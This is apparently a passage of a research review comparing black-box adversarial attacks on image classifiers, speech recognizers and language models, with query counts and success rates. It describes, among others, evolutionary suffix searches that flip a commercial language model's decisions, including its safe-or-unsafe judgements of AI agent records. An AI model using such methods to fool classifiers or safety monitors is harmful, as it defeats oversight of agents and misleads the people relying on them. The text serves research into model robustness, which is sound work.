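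DACES saves queries by not checking every candidate. At first it queries only the one closest to the original and assumes that the others also have a wrong label. Once the closest candidate gets the correct label, the attack checks the six that matter most for the next generation, and later all 23. Duwe and colleagues report that this allows 80% more generations with the same number of queries.

Duwe and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 200 ImageNet images for each of seven classifiers, with 30,000 queries per image. The baselines were HSJA, Dong's attack, the Triangle Attack, and CGBA, which searches for the boundary along a semicircle. They summarize each run by the area under its curve of distance against queries. Dividing that area by 30,000 gives the average L2 distance during the run, which is higher than the final distance.

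| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Average of seven classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 3.6 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| HSJA | 4.1 | 2.8 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Dong's evolutionary attack | 7.1 | 5.4 | 12.7 | 8.5 |
| Triangle Attack | 6.4 | 5.4 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| CGBA | 12.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 |

DACES has the best average because it does fairly well on every classifier, while CGBA does very well on some and badly on others. Picking the best result of all five attacks for each image gave an average final distance of 1.44, compared with 2.26 without DACES, so DACES often did well on images where the other attacks did poorly.

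On the small images of CIFAR-100, DACES came third on average, and Dong's older attack beat it on three of the four classifiers. Duwe and colleagues tuned DACES automatically but ran the other attacks with their original settings, which may have given DACES an advantage.

A clearer benefit is speed. DACES took 25 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 75 for CGBA and 300 for Dong's attack, which makes only one new candidate at a time and so can't use the hardware efficiently.

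### Turning labels into distances

The attacker can also avoid the plateau by searching over directions instead of images. For each direction θ, let g(θ) be the distance from the original image to the nearest image in that direction with the wanted label. This distance usually changes gradually as θ changes, so the attacker can estimate its gradient. In the two-pixel example, g is 0.63 towards the starting image and 0.45 in the best direction.

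Measuring g, the distance to the decision boundary in a given direction, takes a binary search, but comparing two directions takes only one query. The attacker changes the direction slightly, keeps the same distance from the original image, and checks the label. If the new image still has the label the attacker wants, the boundary is closer in the new direction. Sign-OPT estimates the gradient of g from many such comparisons.

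Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, calculate how much these yes-or-no answers lose. With q random directions in d dimensions, the expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

(1/d)·(2(q − 1)/π + 1),

compared with q/d when the attacker can measure exact slopes. For large q, the estimate is therefore about 64% as good. At the boundary, then, a label is not much less informative than a score. Label-only attacks are expensive for other reasons too, including the queries needed to find the boundary and choose the size of each step.

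Ma and colleagues add surrogate gradients in two ways. Prior-Sign-OPT gives the surrogate's gradient the same weight as each random direction, which makes poor use of a good surrogate. Even if the surrogate's gradient were exactly right, the estimate would have a cosine of only 1/√q with the true gradient, where q is the number of directions, or about 0.14 for 50 directions. Prior-OPT uses binary searches to measure how much the surrogate's direction helps and weights it accordingly, but needs more queries per step.

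The next table shows the average L2 distance over 1,000 ImageNet images, after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. Dong's attack, HSJA and Sign-OPT do not use a surrogate model.

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Vision transformer, untargeted | Vision transformer, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong's evolutionary attack | 10.8 | 15.6 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
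| HSJA | 11.6 | 19.5 | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.8 | 16.3 | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT, one surrogate | 5.8 | 11.7 | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| Prior-OPT, one surrogate | 4.0 | 19.8 | 5.2 | 11.1 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT, two surrogates | 4.2 | 10.8 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 3.1 | 18.0 | 3.6 | 12.7 |

In the untargeted attack on Inception-v4, using one surrogate cut Sign-OPT's final distance by 54%. Prior-OPT reached Sign-OPT's final distance in 3,000 to 4,000 queries instead of 10,000, at least 60% fewer. That is at the upper end of the query reductions P-RGF achieved with scores.

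The gain is smaller when the surrogate is unlike the target. When a ResNet-50 was the only surrogate for the vision transformer, both new methods did slightly worse than Sign-OPT in the untargeted attack.

In targeted attacks, Prior-OPT led Prior-Sign-OPT early on but finished behind both it and Dong's attack. Ma and colleagues suggest that Prior-OPT's binary searches aren't worth the queries they use when the surrogate's gradient poorly approximates the target model's.

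The random directions are still necessary. In targeted attacks on another transformer, GC ViT, Prior-Sign-OPT with only one surrogate's gradient stopped improving early and brought 2.7% of the images within the distance limit. Adding random directions raised this to 62.9% after 20,000 queries.

### Having the label and being close enough

When a targeted attack starts from an image of the target class, every candidate it keeps has the target label, so its success rate is 100% if only the label counts. Ma and colleagues count a success only if the L2 distance from the original image is below √(0.001·d), where d is the number of values in the image. This threshold corresponds to a typical change of about 0.032 per value. By this standard, Sign-OPT succeeded against GC ViT on 1.0% of the images after 1,000 queries, 30.2% after 10,000 and 61.2% after 20,000.

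Duwe and colleagues report a 100% success rate for DACES, but this refers to its initial search, which only has to find some change that alters the label. It doesn't show how often the final change would be small enough for a given purpose.

### How long a better start helps

A better starting image mostly helps when the query budget is small. With the fractal start, EvolBA's average distance was 23% to 44% smaller at 2,000 queries, but by 30,000 queries it ranged from 1% smaller to 4% larger.

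Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern when they started Prior-OPT from a white-box attack on the surrogate. On Inception-v4, this raised the success rate within the distance limit from 17.8% to 64.7% at 1,000 queries. At 10,000 queries, the ordinary start did slightly better (99.1% against 98.1%). The surrogate start still helped Brunner and colleagues' slower attack at 10,000 queries, raising its success rate from 68.8% to 79.6%.

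In the face recognition experiments, the attack first started from the same photograph that the model used for comparison. An attacker might not have that photograph, so Dong and colleagues repeated the test with a different picture of the same person. The distances were almost the same after 100,000 queries, but the researchers don't report results for fewer queries, where the choice of starting image would probably matter more.

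*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) focuses on small query budgets. It argues that starting directions chosen without prior knowledge are often far from the decision boundary and hard to improve with fewer than 100 queries.

### Do evolutionary attacks lead?

Dong's attack clearly led in 2019, but it no longer does in untargeted attacks. Ma and colleagues tested it against Sign-OPT, which also uses no surrogate, on eight ImageNet classifiers with 10,000 queries for each attack. Sign-OPT had the higher success rate within the distance limit on all eight, by margins ranging from about 3 percentage points on ResNet-101 to 22 on the Swin Transformer.

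In targeted attacks, Dong's attack roughly matches the best methods that don't use a surrogate. It did slightly better than Sign-OPT on Inception-v4 and about as well on the vision transformer, but worse than Prior-Sign-OPT on both.

DACES is competitive among untargeted attacks. It had the best results on the ImageNet ResNets, but not on VGG-16 or the vision transformer. Duwe and colleagues didn't compare it with Sign-OPT or Prior-OPT, and Ma and colleagues didn't include CGBA, so these experiments don't give a single ranking of all the attacks.

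Much of the recent work builds on other methods. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) describes two versions of CGBA as the state of the art, and *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) moves CGBA's search into a compressed space. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) extends ray search and includes Dong's attack only as a baseline.

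Ma and colleagues didn't give the evolutionary attack a surrogate, so the lead of the surrogate-guided methods doesn't show that evolution is a worse way to search. The attack's mutations are already biased towards the original image, and an attacker could also bias them along a surrogate's gradient. Without a test of that combination, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the search method and how much from the missing prior knowledge.

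## Why do targeted searches fail when there are many possible outputs?

In some published tests, targeted searches fail far more often than untargeted ones on the same model. Many of these failures seem to come more from running out of queries than from the number of possible outputs, since a search that gets enough feedback can find one output among millions in a few hundred queries.

### The same searches with and without a target

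Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, ran three searches against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, first aiming for any wrong label and then for a particular one. Each search evolved a pattern of 32 by 32 tiles in three colours, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The last two columns give the total number of queries, including those used in failed attacks, divided by the number of images solved.

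| Search | Success, untargeted | Success, targeted | Queries per success, untargeted | Queries per success, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1) strategy | 70.7% | 6.2% | 4,240 | 155,000 |
| NES | 89.8% | 4.2% | 1,670 | 229,000 |
| CMA-ES | 99.9% | 77.1% | 295 | 7,110 |

With CMA-ES, a targeted success took 24 times as many queries as an untargeted one, not far from the factor of 16 in Mahmood and Rathbun's figures. The other two searches did much worse. The untargeted runs had an L∞ limit of 0.05, but no limit is stated for the targeted results, so a difference in limits could explain part of the gap.

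The untargeted searches also benefited from luck. CMA-ES made 25 candidates per generation and needed a median of 21 queries, so for half the images, a random pattern in the first generation fooled the model before any evolution took place. A targeted search can't rely on such luck. If the random patterns that fool the model were spread evenly over ImageNet's 999 wrong labels, reaching one particular label by chance would take 999 times as many queries. CMA-ES needed only 24 times as many for its targeted search, so it must have made good use of the target's score.

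Qiu and colleagues think CMA-ES may have performed best because it keeps a population, though they say this needs further study. The CMA-ES covariance matrix probably contributed little, since it has 4.7 million distinct entries here and the search had only 10,000 queries to estimate them. NES used a single random sample per step, so its 4.2% is a poor guide to how it would perform with more samples.

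Many of the failed runs would probably have succeeded with a larger query budget. In tests by Meunier and colleagues, CMA-ES reached the target label on every image when allowed up to 100,000 queries, although those tests used a different classifier and finer tiles.

### Classes that resemble each other

Some targets are harder to reach than others within the same model. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes with pattern-producing networks, most classes reached high confidence, but classes 157 to 286 had noticeably lower confidence. These are dogs and cats, which ImageNet divides much more finely than, say, cars.

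Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is that AlexNet was trained on so many images of dogs and cats that it learned to recognize them better and is harder to fool about them. The other is that it is hard for the search to find an image that scores high for one breed, such as a Japanese spaniel, without also scoring high for a similar breed, such as a Blenheim spaniel.

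The second explanation depends on how a classifier computes its confidence. The classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and uses a softmax to turn these scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With one other class, the target's logit must be 4.6 higher for the target to get 99% of the probability. With 129 other classes that have equal logits, it must be about 9.5 higher than each of them, which is only about double the difference.

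Getting any lead at all may be the harder part. Suppose a mutation adds a feature such as floppy ears, which raises the logits of the target and nine similar breeds by the same amount. At first this helps the target, because the ten breeds take probability from all the other classes. Once they have nearly all of it, the target stays at about 10% however much of the feature is added. The search then needs a feature that distinguishes the target from the other nine breeds.

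Evolution can sometimes find an image that scores high for a specific class even when other classes are similar. In the same experiments, the best images for three kinds of lizard looked much alike, as did those for three kinds of toy dog, yet each scored high for its own class. Small differences between images were evidently enough in these cases.

Adding up the confidences for all the dog classes could test the two explanations. If the evolved images produced a high total spread across many breeds, competition between the breeds would be the main problem. A low total would suggest that AlexNet is hard to fool about dogs of any kind. The explanations also suggest different defences. Adding classes would make sense if the problem is competition between breeds, and adding training images would make sense if AlexNet is hard to fool about dogs in general.

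### Attacking a speech recognizer

A speech recognizer has far more possible outputs than an image classifier because it can return a phrase of any length. In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) attacked Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns recordings into text. They gave each of 100 recordings from the Common Voice collection a random target of two different words from the 1,000 most common in English. The attack had to add noise to each recording until DeepSpeech transcribed it as exactly those two words.

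The attack uses the network's logits but not its weights, so it is score-based. Taori and colleagues also simplified how DeepSpeech picks its final text. DeepSpeech normally tracks 500 possible transcripts as it works through the recording, but in these experiments it took the most likely symbol at each moment.

DeepSpeech divides each second of sound into 50 frames and gives every frame a probability for each letter, the space and a special blank symbol. To get the text, it takes the most probable symbol in each frame, merges repeated neighbours and then deletes the blanks. If "–" stands for the blank, the sequence "aab––b" becomes "ab–b" and then "abb". Many sequences therefore produce the same text.

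The attack's fitness has to allow for all of these sequences, and for this Taori and colleagues used the loss that such networks are trained with, called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The probability of a phrase p is the sum, over every sequence π that collapses to p, of the product of the frame probabilities:

Pr(p) = Σ_π Π_i y_i(π_i).

Here y_i(π_i) is the probability of symbol π_i at frame i. The CTC loss is −log Pr(p), and a candidate's fitness is the negative of that loss.

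A small invented example has three frames and the target "hi".

| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| i | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| blank | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The top symbols are "h––", so the transcript is "h". The five sequences that collapse to "hi" ("hhi", "hii", "hi–", "h–i" and "–hi") have a total probability of 0.264, which gives a loss of 1.33. If a mutation raises the "i" in the second frame from 0.30 to 0.34 and lowers the blank there from 0.40 to 0.36, the transcript is still "h", but the probability of "hi" rises to 0.281 and the loss falls to 1.27. The attack can therefore use the loss to identify a better candidate before the transcript changes.

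### Momentum mutation and the switch near the target

The search is a genetic algorithm much like GenAttack, except that only the best candidates can become parents. Taori and colleagues filter the mutation noise to keep only frequencies above 7 kHz, because people hear these less well. The recordings contain nothing above 8 kHz, so the noise has to fit into the top eighth of the frequency range, which could exclude some solutions.

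The mutation probability changes from one generation to the next according to a rule that they call momentum mutation:

p_new = α·p_old + β / |current best score − previous best score|.

When the best score barely changes, the second term is large and mutations become more frequent. For example, with α = 0.9, β = 0.001 and a current probability of 0.01, a score change of 1 leaves the probability at 0.01, while a change of 0.01 raises it to about 0.11. This is meant to help because a mutation may be useful only in combination with others, and when mutations are rare, each one dies out before the others appear. If the score doesn't change at all, the printed formula divides by zero, so the code presumably has some safeguard.

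GenAttack's improved version does the opposite and makes mutations rarer and smaller when progress stops. Either rule can make sense, because a search stuck at a local optimum needs bigger changes to escape, while a search close to a solution needs smaller ones to avoid undoing its progress. Taori and colleagues report that momentum mutation converges faster than a fixed probability, but they give no figures.

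Once the best candidate's transcript is within two edits of the target, the attack stops evolving candidates and estimates the gradient of the CTC loss one audio value at a time, much as ZOO does. A five-second recording at 16,000 values per second has 80,000 values, so a full estimate would take about 80,000 queries. The attack therefore tests only 100 randomly chosen values in each generation.

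Each generation tests only 100 of the 80,000 audio values, so testing every value once would take 800 generations. On average, those 100 values contain 0.125% of the squared gradient. By this stage, only one or two letters are usually wrong. If a wrong letter spans five frames, it covers 1,600 values, and only about two of the 100 tested values fall within it. The other tests can still help a little because DeepSpeech also uses the surrounding sound.

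### Near misses

After 1,000 generations, 22% of the recordings produced exactly the target phrase, and 35% did after 3,000. The final average distance from the target was 2.3 edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. If this average includes the successes, the failures were on average about 3.5 edits away.

The errors must have been concentrated in the runs that stalled. If an average of 2.3 errors per phrase had fallen at random, only about 10% of the phrases would have had none, but 35% were exactly right.

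Taori and colleagues also report a similarity of 89.25% between the final transcripts and the targets, which sounds much better than 35%. But they divide the number of edits by the length of the original transcript, which was usually longer than the two-word target. Dividing 2.3 edits by the length of an 11-character target would give a similarity of 79%. They argue that a near miss can still count as a successful attack, since people and speech systems tolerate typos. That depends on the typo, because a single edit can also change the meaning, for example by turning "now" into "not".

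### What the other speech attacks had in common

Taori and colleagues compare their result with two others from the same year. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava used a genetic algorithm to attack a network that recognizes single words, and succeeded 87% of the time. Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech with full access to its gradients and succeeded every time. The table gives the figures for all three as Taori and colleagues report them.

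| | Single-word attack | Two-word attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 87% | 35% | 100% |
| Model | Small convolutional classifier | DeepSpeech | DeepSpeech |
| Possible outputs | Up to 50 | Any phrase | Any phrase |
| Target | One word | Two random words | A sentence |
| Gradients available | No | No | Yes |
| Loss | Softmax | CTC | CTC |
| Recordings | Speech Commands | Common Voice | Common Voice |
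| Similarity to original sound | 89% (listeners) | 94.6% (correlation) | 99.9% (correlation) |

The single-word and two-word attacks both use genetic algorithms but differ in almost everything else. The drop in success rate from 87% to 35% could come from the number of outputs, but also from the deeper network, the different recordings or the amount of noise allowed. Needing two words instead of one doesn't fully explain the drop, because if each word independently had an 87% chance, both would come out right 76% of the time.

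The white-box attack is a much closer comparison, because both attacks used the same model, the same loss and the first 100 recordings from the same test set. The white-box attack's targets were whole sentences, which should be harder than the black-box attack's two-word targets, and it still changed the sound less. DeepSpeech could return just as many phrases in both cases, so a large output space doesn't by itself prevent a targeted attack.

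The white-box results also suggest that solutions existed for most of the recordings on which the genetic attack failed. But unlike the genetic attack, the white-box attack didn't have to put its noise above 7 kHz, so the genetic attack might have had fewer solutions to find, or none for some recordings. A white-box attack under the same filter would show whether those solutions existed.

### Do millions of outputs explain the difficulty?

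Taori and colleagues say that attacks on speech recognizers should be expected to succeed less often than attacks on image classifiers, because a speech recognizer has millions of possible outputs and an image classifier has tens or hundreds of classes. Their targets came from a list of 999,000 ordered word pairs (1,000 × 999).

The counting bound, though, depends only on the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one pair among 999,000, and six can single out one word among 50. The list of pairs is about 20,000 times as long, but choosing from it takes only about three and a half times as much information. The attacker already knows which phrase is wanted and has to find a sound that produces it. Still, a long list of outputs is a serious obstacle only if the attacker can't tell from the model's answers which candidate sounds are closer to producing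 that phrase.

A simplified case shows the effect of such partial credit. Suppose a target is ten characters long, each character is one of 27 symbols (26 letters and the space), and the attacker can set each output character separately. If the only feedback is whether the whole text is right, the attacker may need up to 27^10, or about 2 × 10^14, trials. If the attacker also learns which characters are right, each position takes at most 27 trials and the whole text at most 270.

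| Target length | Credit only for the whole text | Credit for each block of five characters | Credit for each character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 characters | 14 million | 14 million | 135 |
| 10 characters | 2 × 10^14 | 29 million | 270 |
| 20 characters | 4 × 10^28 | 57 million | 540 |

These are maximum numbers of trials. The maximum grows exponentially with the length of the target when there is no partial credit, as in the Needle problem, but only in proportion to the length when each correct block or character earns credit. The number of trials therefore depends far more on the size of the pieces that earn credit than on the number of possible outputs.

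DeepSpeech's logits give the search at least as much information as credit for each correct character would, because the CTC loss also reflects changes too small to alter any letter. The attack still failed on 65% of the recordings after 3,000 generations, so a lack of partial credit can't explain these failures either.

A real attacker also can't set each output character separately. DeepSpeech has recurrent layers that carry information forwards and backwards through the recording, so noise that corrects one letter may spoil another. The attacker must also adjust 80,000 sound values to influence about 11 characters. Both problems concern the input and how it affects the output, so they would remain even if the recognizer could output only a few hundred phrases.

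Longer targets are also harder to hit because an attack succeeds only if every character is right. If each character independently has a 95% chance of being right, an 11-character phrase comes out exactly right 57% of the time and a 40-character sentence only 13% of the time. A search can therefore be just as accurate per character on longer targets and still succeed much less often. Single-word classifiers don't have this problem because they choose whole words, so they can't get just one letter wrong.

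### How much would a larger budget help?

Raising the success rate would probably take more than the few extra iterations Taori and colleagues suggest, which they say would also make the recordings noisier. Between generations 1,000 and 3,000, their attack solved 13 of the 78 remaining recordings, or one in six. If every further 2,000 generations solved another sixth of the rest, reaching 90% would take about 24,000 generations in total. This is a guess from two data points, and the last recordings may well be harder than the earlier ones.

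The results are in generations, so the number of queries depends on the population size. With 100 candidates, for example, 3,000 generations would take about 300,000 queries, and 24,000 would take 2.4 million. Estimating the full gradient for a five-second recording takes about 80,000 queries, so the original 3,000 generations would have used fewer queries than four such estimates. The white-box attack gets the full gradient at every step from a single backward pass through the network. The gap between 35% and 100% may therefore mainly reflect how much information each attack had about the gradient.

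### An attack that sees only the transcript

*Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (Khare, Aralikatte and Mani, 2018) uses only the final text instead of the logits. In the "hi" example, the transcript would be "h" both before and after the mutation, so the attack couldn't detect the improvement. Its fitness does include the edit distance between the transcript and the target, which falls when a letter comes out right, but between such changes the search is on a plateau.

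Its second measure of fitness is how similar the altered recording sounds to the original. The attack compares the two measures separately, ranking one candidate above another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Suppose candidate A's transcript is 8 edits from the target and its sound distance from the original is 2, B is 5 edits away with a distance of 4, and C is 8 edits away with a distance of 5. A and B both beat C, but neither beats the other, so the search keeps both. This maintains variety, but it can also waste places in the population, because a barely altered recording will have the smallest sound distance and so can't be beaten, however wrong its transcript is.

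Khare and colleagues started with 100 candidates and ran at most 50 generations. If each generation added about 100 candidates, the search took up to roughly 5,000 queries, a small fraction of what 3,000 generations would take with the same population. The targets ranged in length from two words to one word more than the original sentence, and differed from the original text by about five or six words.

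According to the paper's text, the final transcripts were on average 1.0 words from the target on DeepSpeech and 1.83 on Kaldi, another speech recognizer. The paper's results table has larger errors, between 1.5 and 2.14 on DeepSpeech, depending on the algorithm, and 3.33 on Kaldi. By either set of DeepSpeech figures, the attack got most of the way to the target with a small budget. But Khare and colleagues don't report how often the transcript matched the target exactly, so their results can't be compared with the 35%. In one example, the target was "all of these" and the transcript was "all of these shapes".

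They also ran the attack by Taori and colleagues on the same recordings and targets, and it ended 5.0 words from the target, hardly closer than it began. That attack has access to the logits and theirs doesn't, so it would be odd if it were really so much worse. One likely reason is that it ran for too few generations. If Khare and colleagues gave both attacks 50 generations, the older one had less than 2% of the number its designers used. It also altered the sound slightly less, with a correlation of 0.99 compared with 0.97 to 0.98.

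Both of these attacks date from 2018, and neither result tells us how many queries a current speech recognizer would take.

### When every output is a goal

Having many possible outputs makes a targeted search harder, but it can help a search that pursues all of them at once. The Innovation Engine, a method that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced in 2015, does this with the MAP-Elites archive, so a good image for one class can become the parent of a better image for another.

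In *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* (2016), Lehman, Risi and Clune extended the method from images to three-dimensional objects. They rendered each object from six angles, ran a classifier on each image, and multiplied the six confidences for each class. A high score is hard to reach this way, because an object that scores 0.9 from every angle gets only 0.53 overall.

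Specific dog breeds were again hard to reach in preliminary experiments by Lehman and colleagues, so they added broader classes, such as "dog", as extra goals. These give partial credit that the original classes don't, because the score for a broad class is the sum of the confidences for all the specific classes within it. Suppose an object gets 6% for each of ten spaniel breeds. That is a low score for any one breed, but the object scores 60% as a "spaniel", so it stays in the archive, and later mutations can make it look more like a particular breed.

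The search also spends less effort on unproductive classes. Each class has a counter that starts at 10 and sets its chance of supplying the next parent. The counter drops by one whenever a child of that class's best object fails to improve on any class, and returns to 10 when a child succeeds.

*Cultivating Open-Earedness with Sound Objects discovered by Open-Ended Evolutionary Systems* (2024) measures how often progress passes between classes. It applies an Innovation Engine to synthetic sounds, with about 500 classes from a sound classifier as goals. During a run, each class gained an average of 34.3 new best sounds, of which 21.7 (63%) came from a parent that was the best in a different class. In the earlier work with images, the share was 17.9%.

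These jumps don't prove that the extra goals help, because a search for one class might have done just as well without them. The sound experiment tested this for ten classes. Searches with only one goal scored about as well as the archive or somewhat better, although the results varied a lot and the winning sounds took more complex networks to produce. The researchers suggest that their choice of ten classes may explain these scores, but single-class searches had also matched the archive in the 2014 image experiments.

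*Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) offers some evidence to the contrary. It describes a search that keeps as few as 50 candidates, each the best for a different subset of 14 goals. On an image-generation problem, this search beat a simple single-objective search, and its performance depended on children becoming the best for subsets other than their parents'.

One shared archive may take far fewer trials than 500 separate searches to get good results in all 500 classes, even if it scores no better in any of them. An attacker with a single target benefits from the archive only if some of the other outputs are steps toward that target. In the ten-character example, an archive that kept the best candidate for the target's first letter, its first two letters and so on would need at most 270 trials, even with no other partial credit from the model. An archive of 500 unrelated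 phrases would not reduce the number of trials.

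## Does the same limit hold for models that write text?

A language model can produce far more outputs than an image classifier, but an attacker rarely needs one exact output. The attacker may want to change a single decision from a short list, such as "yes" to "no", and a few thousand queries can be enough for that. A looser goal is to get any reply in a broad set, such as any reply in formal language. Making the model write one exact string is harder, and for long strings and short prompts there is a limit that no number of queries can overcome.

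### Counting outputs and prompts

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^t strings of t tokens, which is 2.5 billion for two tokens and about 10^47 for ten.

A broad set is easier to reach because it contains many strings. If only the first of ten tokens matters, 50,000^9 different strings count as a success, and a random guess again has a 1 in 50,000 chance of succeeding. As with images, the difficulty of random guessing depends on the share of guesses that succeed, not on the length of the reply.

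The number of prompts is also limited. If the model always picks the most likely next token, each prompt produces only one output. There are about 50,000^k prompts of up to k tokens, so they can produce at most about one in 50,000^(t−k) strings of t tokens. For example, ten-token prompts cannot produce at least 99.99% of eleven-token strings. Attacks on image classifiers don't have this problem because there are vastly more images than labels.

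An attacker who can write a long enough prompt may not need to search at all. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* that a model that is good at repeating text will output any string it is asked to repeat. Producing an exact string is therefore a hard search problem mainly when the attacker can't make that request, for example because the prompt must be short.

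### Changing one decision

In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked Jev, a commercial language model that makes decisions instead of writing text. A developer asks a question with fixed answer options, and Jev returns a probability for each option. The attacker can't change the question but can add up to 32 tokens to the end of the document that Jev is judging. The added text, or suffix, can't contain words that name the subject of the question, so the correct answer stays the same.

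The evolutionary search keeps the 16 best suffixes and makes 64 new ones per generation, mostly by replacing, inserting, deleting or moving words, and occasionally by combining two suffixes. Fitness is essentially the probability of the wrong answer, with a small penalty for length. Parents compete with their children for the 16 places, so this is a larger version of the (1+1) strategy with some crossover.

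The search could use up to 2,000 queries, or about 30 generations, for each of 20 target documents per dataset. Liu and colleagues also searched for universal suffixes, meant to work on many documents. They scored each candidate by its average effect on ten training documents, so the limit of 5,000 candidates allowed up to about 50,000 queries. They then tested the best suffix on 30 held-out documents (24 for 20 Newsgroups).

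The table shows how often each attack changed a correct and confident decision. The email figure in the first column comes from 28 searches on nine emails. The last two datasets contain records of AI agents' actions, which Jev classifies as safe or unsafe. For these two, suffixes could have 64 tokens and the universal search had 3,000 candidates.

| Dataset | One search per document | Universal suffix, held-out documents |
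|---|---|---|
| Emails | 39% | 47% |
| TREC questions | 65% | 57% |
| AG News | 30% | 10% |
| DBpedia | 5% | 63% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 45% | 33% |
| Patent abstracts | 30% | 67% |
| arXiv abstracts | 40% | 10% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 55% | 42% |
| European court decisions | 15% | 57% |
| Full arXiv papers | 5% | 50% |
| R-Judge (agent records) | 5% | 3% |
| ATBench (agent records) | 15% | 30% |

The samples are small. One document changes most figures in the first column by five percentage points and those in the second by about three, so only the large differences mean much.

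Many of the failures are due to the search and its query budget. On DBpedia, single-document searches succeeded on one target in 20, but the universal suffix changed 63% of the held-out decisions. The universal search could use up to 25 times as many queries, which probably explains part of the difference. The success rate of the single-document searches was also still rising at 2,000 queries.

The results on AG News and arXiv abstracts show even more clearly that good solutions existed and the searches failed to find them. The universal searches on these datasets used all 5,000 candidates and produced suffixes that worked on only 10% of the held-out documents. But a suffix that Liu and colleagues had found on full arXiv papers worked on 90–100% of the documents they tested from each dataset, without any further search.

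The search depended on the scores. In a comparison on three emails with 1,500 queries each, random mutation that ignored the scores never raised the probability of the wrong answer above 0.07. The evolutionary search succeeded on one email and reached 0.48 on the other two. Hill climbing, which keeps a single candidate, succeeded on the same email but reached only about 0.25 on the others. Three emails are too few to show whether keeping a population of candidates helps.

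The starting text also mattered. In the email experiments, all three searches that began with one starting text succeeded, while all three that began with another failed. Liu and colleagues had written both texts after seeing what earlier searches converged on, and they used the successful one to start the searches on the nine other text datasets. It changed no decisions on those datasets by itself, so the searches were still needed. But the budget of 2,000 queries doesn't include the 47,183 queries used in the email searches, some of which produced this prior knowledge.

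### Reaching a broad set of replies

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate which kinds of output a model can produce by sampling prompts and looking only at the replies. They first divide the possible outputs into N groups, for example by length or by how formal the text is. If random prompts lead to a group with probability p, the chance of missing it in m samples is (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one of N such groups is then at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, the number of samples must be at least

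m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p),

and their theorem also requires m to be at least N. The next table applies the formula to groups that are all equally likely (p = 1/N), with δ = 0.05.

| What the attacker distinguishes | Number of groups | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of reply | 2 | 6 |
| Ten kinds of reply | 10 | 51 |
| Every single token | 50,000 | 691,000 |
| Every two-token string | 2.5 billion | 62 billion |
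| Every ten-token string | 10^47 | 10^49 |

These numbers are for finding every group, and a targeted attacker needs only one. Still, they show why the width of the target matters so much in a blind search. Cheng and colleagues recommend using a manageable number of groups, such as two.

Broad sets aren't always easy to reach with ordinary requests. Cheng and colleagues asked three models, each with three to four billion parameters, for stories with a given level of formality on a scale from 0 to 1. After every attempt, they told the model how far off it was, and they accepted errors of up to 0.1. After five turns, none of the models could cover the whole range from most starting points. When the first request included five examples, two of the three could.

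The researchers had checked by hand that some input could produce text at both extremes, so the failures there came from the prompts they sampled. Their guarantee covers only the chosen distribution of prompts, so an unusual prompt might still succeed. An evolutionary search might find one, because the attacker can measure the formality of each reply and keep the better prompts, even if the model returns no probabilities.

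### Which single tokens can a short prompt produce?

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested single tokens, the shortest possible exact strings. They searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, placed before a Wikipedia passage of 8 to 32 tokens, would make a chosen token the model's top prediction for the next token.

On three models, they found such a prompt for the token that actually came next in over 97% of 5,000 cases. For the 75 tokens that were already most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. When they drew targets evenly from the model's whole ranking of tokens, the rate for one model, Falcon-7b, fell to 46%. Even so, some of the least likely tokens became the top prediction after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

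These rates are lower bounds on what is reachable, because a failed search may have missed a prompt that works. A shortage of possible prompts can't explain the failures, because Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 10^48 ten-token prompts.

The rates also don't predict how often a black-box attack would succeed. For prompts of four tokens or more, Bhargava and colleagues used a method that calculates gradients from the model's weights. A black-box search with a realistic budget might find far fewer of the same prompts.

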